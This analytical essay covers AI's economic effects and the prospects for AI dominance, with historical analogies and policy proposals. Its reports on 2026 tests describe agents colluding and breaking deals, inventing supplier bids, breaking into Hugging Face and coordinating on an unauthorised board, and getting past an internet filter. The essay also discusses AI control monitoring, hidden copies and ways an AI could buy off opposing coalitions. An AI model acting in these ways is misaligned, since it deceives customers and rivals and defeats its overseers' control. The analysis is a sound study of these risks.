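Demirer and colleagues summarise this bottleneck with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number says how easily one kind of work can replace another. Zero means that it can't replace it at all, and higher numbers mean that it can do so more easily. In a formula that economists often use, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

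Y = [½A^(−3) + ½H^(−3)]^(−1/3),

where A is the work AI does, H is the work people do, and Y is output. All three start at 1, and the equal weights are only for illustration. If AI's work rises by 180% and people do no more than before, output rises by 24%. If AI's work becomes infinite, output rises by only 26%. As with Amdahl's law, the work that AI can't do sets the limit.

In four large app stores, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use. People have limited time for apps, so the new ones mostly compete with each other and with older ones.

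*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), an earlier study of 160,000 developers, found a similar gap between activity and results. It estimates that in the United States, AI wrote 29% of new functions (small blocks of code) in the programming language Python. But AI had raised the amount of code programmers contributed online by only 3.6%.

### AI agents and company profits

Large companies are giving AI agents more to do. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey. Among companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said they were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%.

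AI's effect on company profits is still limited. According to ITPro, 37% of respondents said AI had affected their company's earnings at all, the same share as the year before. One reason is that AI costs money to run, and some companies are only now finding out how much. Agents are also still rare in most parts of a business. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of respondents are scaling them in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

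The survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026, and its data are self-reported. Profit can also be a poor measure of AI's effects. If every company in an industry cuts its costs by the same amount, competition may lead them to pass most of the savings on to customers.

### A year with a vending machine

Developers, not AI systems, decided what to do with all that extra code. To see what AI does with resources of its own, the testing company Andon Labs created Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine for a year. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day, and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days of payments. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and keep the machine stocked, and some suppliers try to cheat it.

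Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* notes that even the best models make only a small fraction of this.

In July 2026 Andon Labs ran a version of its vending test in which three models competed on the same simulated street in San Francisco. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182, a record for the competitive version. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with its rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that one of its rivals, GPT-5.6 Sol, suggested that everyone keep to a minimum price and soon charged less.

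The $11,182 is about 18% of the human estimate, but the comparison is unfair because Claude Opus 5 had to share its customers. Newer models don't always make more money. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7, while behaving better than other recent Claude models. Good behaviour may have reduced its earnings, though one model's results are not enough to establish that.

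### A real shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs have also let Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, in 2025, the AI shopkeeper, named Claudius, lost money. Staff talked it into selling them metal cubes at a large loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, in which losing weeks became rare and the business opened branches in New York and London.

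Better models were only part of the reason. Anthropic also gave Claudius a system for tracking customers, showed it what it had paid for each item, and told it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second AI agent, which acted as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled. The chief executive also approved requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

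Claudius was still easy to fool. It agreed to buy onions at a price fixed months ahead, then dropped the plan when someone pointed out that American law bans such contracts. It offered an employee a job as a security guard, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the pay of $10 an hour was below California's minimum wage. The system did worse when Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test it. Futurism reports that the agents started with $1,000 and went broke after buying a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish.

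Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it too generous. A few months later, Claude Opus 5 had the opposite fault in a simulation, where it made money partly by treating customers badly. The two settings were very different, since real people were trying to trick Claudius, while Andon Labs had told Opus 5 to make more money than its rivals. Still, the results suggest that gullibility may not hold AI agents back for long. Opus 5's methods might fail outside the simulation, because a real shop that refused refunds would risk losing its customers or ending up in court.

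### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a general explanation for gaps like these in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish a system's capability, or how well it can do tasks, from its power, or how much it can change its environment. In their view, humans became powerful through technology rather than better brains, and they can use AI the same way. They argue that a system gains power only when people connect it to things that matter, which people can do slowly and with checks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did.

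Project Vend is a small example of the distinction between ability and influence. The model, Claudius, could compare suppliers and choose what to order, but Anthropic did not let it make payments. It had to ask a person before each purchase, and a more intelligent model would have had to do the same.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The persuasion experiments come close to testing this prediction but don't settle it, because a person who changes their mind about a policy or gives away part of a £1 bonus loses very little.

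Critics can reply that capability is a way to get power. People give capable systems more access because they are useful, as large companies are now doing with agents, and a company that waits may lose business to one that doesn't. A persuasive system could also talk people into giving it access, and a system that is good at computer security could break in without permission. In 2026, AI agents under test entered the computer systems of real organisations. If systems can gain access like this, people can stop capable systems from gaining power only while human security and judgement are better than the systems' ability to get around them.

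This is a good reason not to treat the present gap as permanent. But it doesn't show that the gap will close quickly, because getting into a system is much easier than controlling what its owners do. Companies that give agents more work can also take it back, at least while they still have staff who know how to do it.

### Who holds the influence?

Even where AI has changed something, it has mostly acted on someone else's behalf. In the persuasion experiments, AI moved people towards positions that the human debaters had picked. It had no position of its own, so its success was not dominance over other agents.

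Hackenburg and colleagues expect persuasive AI to benefit those who already have money, such as large companies and political campaigns, though small charities could also gain if the technology becomes cheap. AI developers could gain even if everyone had equal access, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

The law also gives the results of AI's work to people and companies. An AI system can't own a bank account or sign a contract in its own name, so the profits from Claudius's shop never belonged to it. Newsroom America mentions Anthropic's recent stock market launch, which gave the company and its investors more to gain or lose but gave Claude no shares or votes.

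The effects found elsewhere are small, but AI research is a partial exception. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI, but that human researchers still controlled the work.

Legal authority doesn't always show who makes the decisions, however. A manager who approves everything an AI system suggests still has the authority to refuse, but has little influence over what happens. To find out how common this is, researchers could record how often people try to overrule AI systems and whether they succeed. The people running Project Vend succeeded when they put the AI chief executive back in charge of the shop, after a member of staff had persuaded Claudius that an employee named Mihir had been elected to the job.

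## What could stop or reverse the trend?

Anthropic's staff could put the AI chief executive back in charge because they controlled the shop, its money and the computers the AI ran on. They would have much more trouble with a system that had hidden copies of itself, or one that their customers could not do without. Weaker parties have held back stronger ones before, but each method depended on conditions that a much more capable machine might remove.

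### How foragers stop would-be rulers

Chimpanzees and gorillas live in hierarchies, and so do people in kingdoms and modern states. But in nomadic foraging bands, men usually can't give other men orders. In 1993 the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that foragers keep themselves equal on purpose, with followers combining to control anyone who tries to control them. He called this a reverse dominance hierarchy. Before then, anthropologists had attributed foragers' equality to circumstances, since people who carry all their possessions can't become much richer than their neighbours.

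*Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* lists ridicule, disobedience, desertion and assassination among the methods groups use against such leaders. Boehm's article, excerpted in P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, collects cases from several continents. The !Kung of southern Africa sometimes executed extremely aggressive men, and some Australian Aboriginal groups killed men who tried to dominate them. Boehm writes that a whole community can readily kill such a man if he has no bodyguards or loyal police.

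Boehm explains in *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic* that a group must also be unanimous to kill a bully, because if some members defend him, the band splits into factions and the fighting does more harm than he did. People need language to tell each other what he has done, since he may pick on his victims one at a time. Spears and other weapons that kill at a distance also let a weak man kill a strong one. Boehm's account of how this began among early humans is speculative, but his evidence for the killings comes from ethnographers' reports.

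Language and weapons are products of intelligence, so in forager bands intelligence helped the weak more than the strong. A machine could take away that advantage. It would have no single body to attack if it ran in many data centres, and people might have to warn one another over networks it controlled. A human ruler with obedient robots would have bodyguards, which a forager lacks. Even without machines, rulers with armed followers have overcome the advantage of the weak and governed most people for thousands of years.

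### How often do states unite against the strongest?

Many political scientists expect states to balance against any state that threatens to dominate the rest, as Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia did against Napoleon. In *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) object that nearly all the evidence for this comes from modern Europe and the global system that followed it. They examine eight other cases, including Assyria, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, and the Americas before and after Columbus, and find that a single state repeatedly came to dominate.

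Their definition of dominance is looser than Bostrom's. They count a system as dominated if one state controls most of it, so Rome counts as dominant even though it never conquered the Parthian Empire to its east. The cases are also premodern or from outside Europe. They show that balancing doesn't always work, but not that it would fail among modern states, which can communicate instantly and know far more about each other's strength.

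Kaufman and colleagues describe several reasons why coalitions against a rising power fail. Every state benefits when someone stops that power, but only those that fight it suffer losses, so each would rather leave the fighting to others. Some join the stronger side to share the spoils or avoid destruction. Leaders may also misjudge which rival is most dangerous, and by weakening an old empire they can help a new one rise.

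The stronger side can make all of this worse. Before it united China in 221 BC, the state of Qin made separate deals with some of its rivals while it attacked others, and bribed their ministers. To see why this works, suppose that a country loses L if the stronger party wins, and that joining the coalition costs it c. Let p be the chance that its joining decides the outcome, and s whatever the stronger party offers it to stay out. Considering only its own interests, it should join only if

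p · L > c + s.

If L is 100 and c is 10, the country joins when its chance of making the difference is above 10%. An offer worth another 10 raises the threshold to 20%. The stronger party also doesn't have to make every country an offer. If a coalition of ten countries needs eight members to win, three successful offers are enough to defeat it.

A capable AI system could make thousands of such offers at once, each suited to the person receiving it. Many people would also depend on the system they were trying to stop, which would increase c. A hospital that used the system to schedule operations, for example, would have to cancel some to join a boycott. People could keep c low by using several suppliers and practising switching between them, but they would have to pay for this long before they needed to switch.

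Russia and later the United States, powers on Europe's edges, entered its conflicts and stopped states that had grown too strong for their neighbours to contain. Against a dominant AI, the only outside powers available might be other AI systems. Conquered peoples with a strong identity of their own tend to rebel, which makes an empire expensive to hold. People might resist machines at least as stubbornly, but a strike or a revolt would do little damage to a ruler that did not need their work.

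### How far behind are the followers?

Other systems can check a leading one only if they are nearly as capable. One way to measure how close they are is to compare closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. The average gap on its capabilities index was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

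The four-month lag looks surprisingly short given that GPT-5.5 came out more than eight months after GPT-5, mainly because Epoch AI uses a lenient test for whether an open model has caught up. It recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counts the open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI requires the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grows to six months.

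The true gap between open and closed models may be even larger. Open models tend to do worse on tests that their developers have not seen, and companies sometimes do not release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that leading open models trailed closed ones in hacking by 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On short tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI warns that the result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the big jumps closed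 models made in April. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at 6 to 7 months in October.

A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability. The developer yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, but by then the best closed model scored 60 on the same index, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2. The difference grows if progress speeds up, as it did between the two developers in Cunningham and colleagues' model. A four-month lead means a twofold advantage if ability doubles every four months, roughly the recent pace for METR's time horizons, but a sixteenfold advantage if it doubles every month.

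### Would rival AI systems check each other?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used the AI model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems like this could fend off millions more attacks. Papadatos, a critic, calls that overstated because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

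The same incident suggests that AI systems won't always act as independent rivals. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined the attack. But these agents all belonged to one developer and were working on the same test. Systems from competing developers would have less reason to cooperate.

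But even real rivals can agree at someone else's expense. European powers competed in the nineteenth century, and their rivalry sometimes helped weaker states. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, however, they agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part. Likewise, a balance among AI systems might stop any one of them from ruling the others but still fail to protect people.

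### People with AI tools

Barak and Edelman expect people with AI tools to stay competitive with AI strategists. Chess is a partial test of this. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and engines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were unusually good at deciding which engine to trust in which position. Engines have improved so much since then that a person now rarely adds anything to their play.

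People might still be able to check the work of a machine they could not beat. In a 2023 experiment on AI control, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues treated GPT-4 as a programmer that might hide flaws in its code. A weaker model, GPT-3.5, reviewed the code, with a small amount of help from human experts. The best combinations of these checks did much better than simple safeguards. However, GPT-4 inserted flaws only because the researchers told it to, and the two models were fairly close in ability. A far stronger system might write code that neither the reviewer nor the experts could understand.

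### Comparative advantage

Perhaps machines would not want to get rid of people, because both could gain from trade. Economists have known since David Ricardo's work in 1817 that this is possible even if one side is better at everything. Suppose a machine and a person can each spend a day writing reports or inspecting buildings:

| | Reports in a day | Inspections in a day | Reports given up per inspection |
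|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Person | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The machine is fifty times better than the person at reports but only ten times better at inspections, so the person has a comparative advantage in inspections. If they trade one inspection for five reports, the person can inspect a building and receive five reports instead of writing two in the same time. The machine's owner gets the inspection for five reports instead of giving up ten. Both gain at any exchange rate between two and ten reports per inspection.

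The range of prices also shows why trade doesn't guarantee the person a living. They can't earn more than ten reports a day, because above that price the machine's owner would have the machine do the inspection. Suppose a day's food costs twelve reports, perhaps because machine owners have bid up the price of farmland to put solar panels on it. The person couldn't live on their wages, although they would still be better off trading than not.

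### What happened to working horses

Something like this happened to horses. The economic historian Gregory Clark notes in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after steam engines arrived. Railways had taken over long journeys, but horses still moved goods and passengers to and from the stations. After motor vehicles arrived, the number fell to less than two million by 1924. Clark points out that every horse could have stayed in work at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have paid for its feed.

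Unlike horses, people can learn new jobs, vote and live on income from shares in the machines. Some customers may also prefer a human nurse or musician. But horses were in high demand for decades after the first steam railways, so plentiful work for people today is only weak evidence that they will have work in the long run.

If people lived on property instead of wages, their safety would depend on others respecting their ownership. The theory of comparative advantage compares trading only with not trading, so it doesn't show that trading is better than taking. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty that guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux. An army expedition found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land in 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld compensation of more than $100 million, but the Sioux refused it because they wanted the land back.

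### Legal rights for AI systems

Peter Salib, a law professor, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think the law could give machines a reason not to attack people. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they consider an AI system with its own goals. Its owner can switch it off or retrain it at any time and keeps whatever the system earns, so it has little to lose by attacking people. People who understand this have a reason to disable it first. Salib and Goldstein treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does.

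They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. Humans and AI systems could then each expect a long series of small gains from trade, which either side would lose by attacking. They think a mere promise not to harm AI systems would work less well, because it would be hard to believe and would create no continuing benefit for both sides.

Suppose trade is worth v a year to the machine, and that it values each year's gains at a fraction δ of the previous year's. Lasting peace is then worth

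v / (1 − δ).

If v is 1 and δ is 0.95, peace is worth 20, so an attack that would gain 10 is not worthwhile. But if human work loses so much value that v falls to 0.1, peace is worth only 2, and the same attack becomes attractive. The proposal is therefore most useful while human work is still valuable. Trade has also failed to prevent wars between human societies that needed each other much more. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

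A more serious objection is that property is a form of power. A system with legal rights could buy computers, pay lobbyists and hire people, and court rulings against it would have effect only as long as someone was strong enough to enforce them. Lawmakers would also have to decide which of ten thousand identical copies had signed a contract. Still, a system that can earn money openly has less reason to hide what it is doing.

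### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argue that governments can deter one another from seeking dominance through AI. They expect any major power to try to stop a rival from gaining AI that could dominate it, first by spying and covertly sabotaging the rival's training runs, then by open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing its data centres. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from trying to build such AI. The three call this arrangement "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and believe that something like it already exists. To make it more stable, they want governments to agree in advance on how they would escalate, and to build data centres away from cities.

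The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation that helped keep the peace in the Cold War. Three researchers at the think tank RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, have questioned the comparison. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone would see, whereas under the new proposal a state has to strike first, based on what it believes is happening inside another country's computers. It might miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one, and the country it attacked might retaliate.

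Attacks on nuclear programmes suggest that sabotage delays a project more reliably than it ends one. In 2009 and 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced them. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, after which Iraq began a larger and more secret weapons programme. The United States did not attack the Soviet programme even when it was the only country with atomic bombs. AI data centres are easier to find than centrifuges, but improvements in algorithms have no physical site to attack.

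The threat to bomb or sabotage data centres is aimed at governments, which may hold back because they have cities and citizens to lose. An AI system with copies in several countries might have little to fear from the bombing of one data centre, and it might be able to stop the sabotage.

### Favouring defence

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in a 2023 essay that people should develop protective technologies faster than those that help attackers. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. A good defence works against any attacker, human or machine, so people don't have to notice the danger in time or agree on whom to fear.

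In computer security, the lag between closed and open models gives defenders a head start. The companies with the best models can let defenders use them to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model that finds the same ones. But users also have to install the fixes. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open model GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

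Defenders also have to fix every flaw that would let an attacker in. If a program has 100 such flaws and defenders have a 99% chance of fixing each one in time, they fix all of them only about 37% of the time. With a 99.9% chance for each flaw, they succeed about 90% of the time. Programmers can do better by proving mathematically that a program is free of certain kinds of flaw. Such a proof holds however clever the attacker is, but it covers only the program, so an attacker could still trick an employee into handing over a password.

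### Limits, pauses and calls to slow down

Developers can also restrict what a system can do, as Anthropic did when it made Claudius ask a person before each payment. Physical experiments are slow, which would give people more time to notice a problem. But restrictions can fail even with today's systems. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test that OpenAI had tried to seal off.

After that attack, OpenAI called a two-week halt to the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

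A longer pause followed after an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access on 20 September and put questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI ended that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and by early October it had not announced a restart. Reuters also reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

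Others wanted the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to bring in outside evaluators, for developers to coordinate how fast they advance, and for international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court.

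The pauses are better evidence than the statements, because the companies lost time in a very competitive market. But each company was reacting to its own accidents, and none had agreed with its rivals to pause together. A developer can pause for three months and still be ahead only if it leads by more than three months. In February 2026 Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would not pause without a significant lead.

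A joint pause is possible. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. Researchers generally complied until a conference at Asilomar in California the following year, then resumed under safety rules. But the field was small, and little money was at stake yet. In 2023 more than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking AI developers to pause their largest training runs for six months, and no major developer is known to have done so. A pause also would not stop a system that has already escaped its developer's control.

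### Who controls the checks?

Whoever operates a check gains power from it. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries gave up the right to nuclear weapons, while the five that had already tested them promised to work towards disarmament. The treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear states low, but all five still have their weapons more than 50 years later. If the leading AI powers sabotaged every new rival, or if governments licensed only companies that could afford extensive safety tests, today's leaders might keep their position in the same way.

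An international agency that could stop any AI project would itself be powerful, since it could decide which countries and companies were allowed to have advanced AI. If it used AI to watch for violations, its officials might come to rely on a system they could no longer check. Requiring several governments to approve each decision would make the agency harder to abuse but also slower, and anyone who won over one of those governments could block its decisions.
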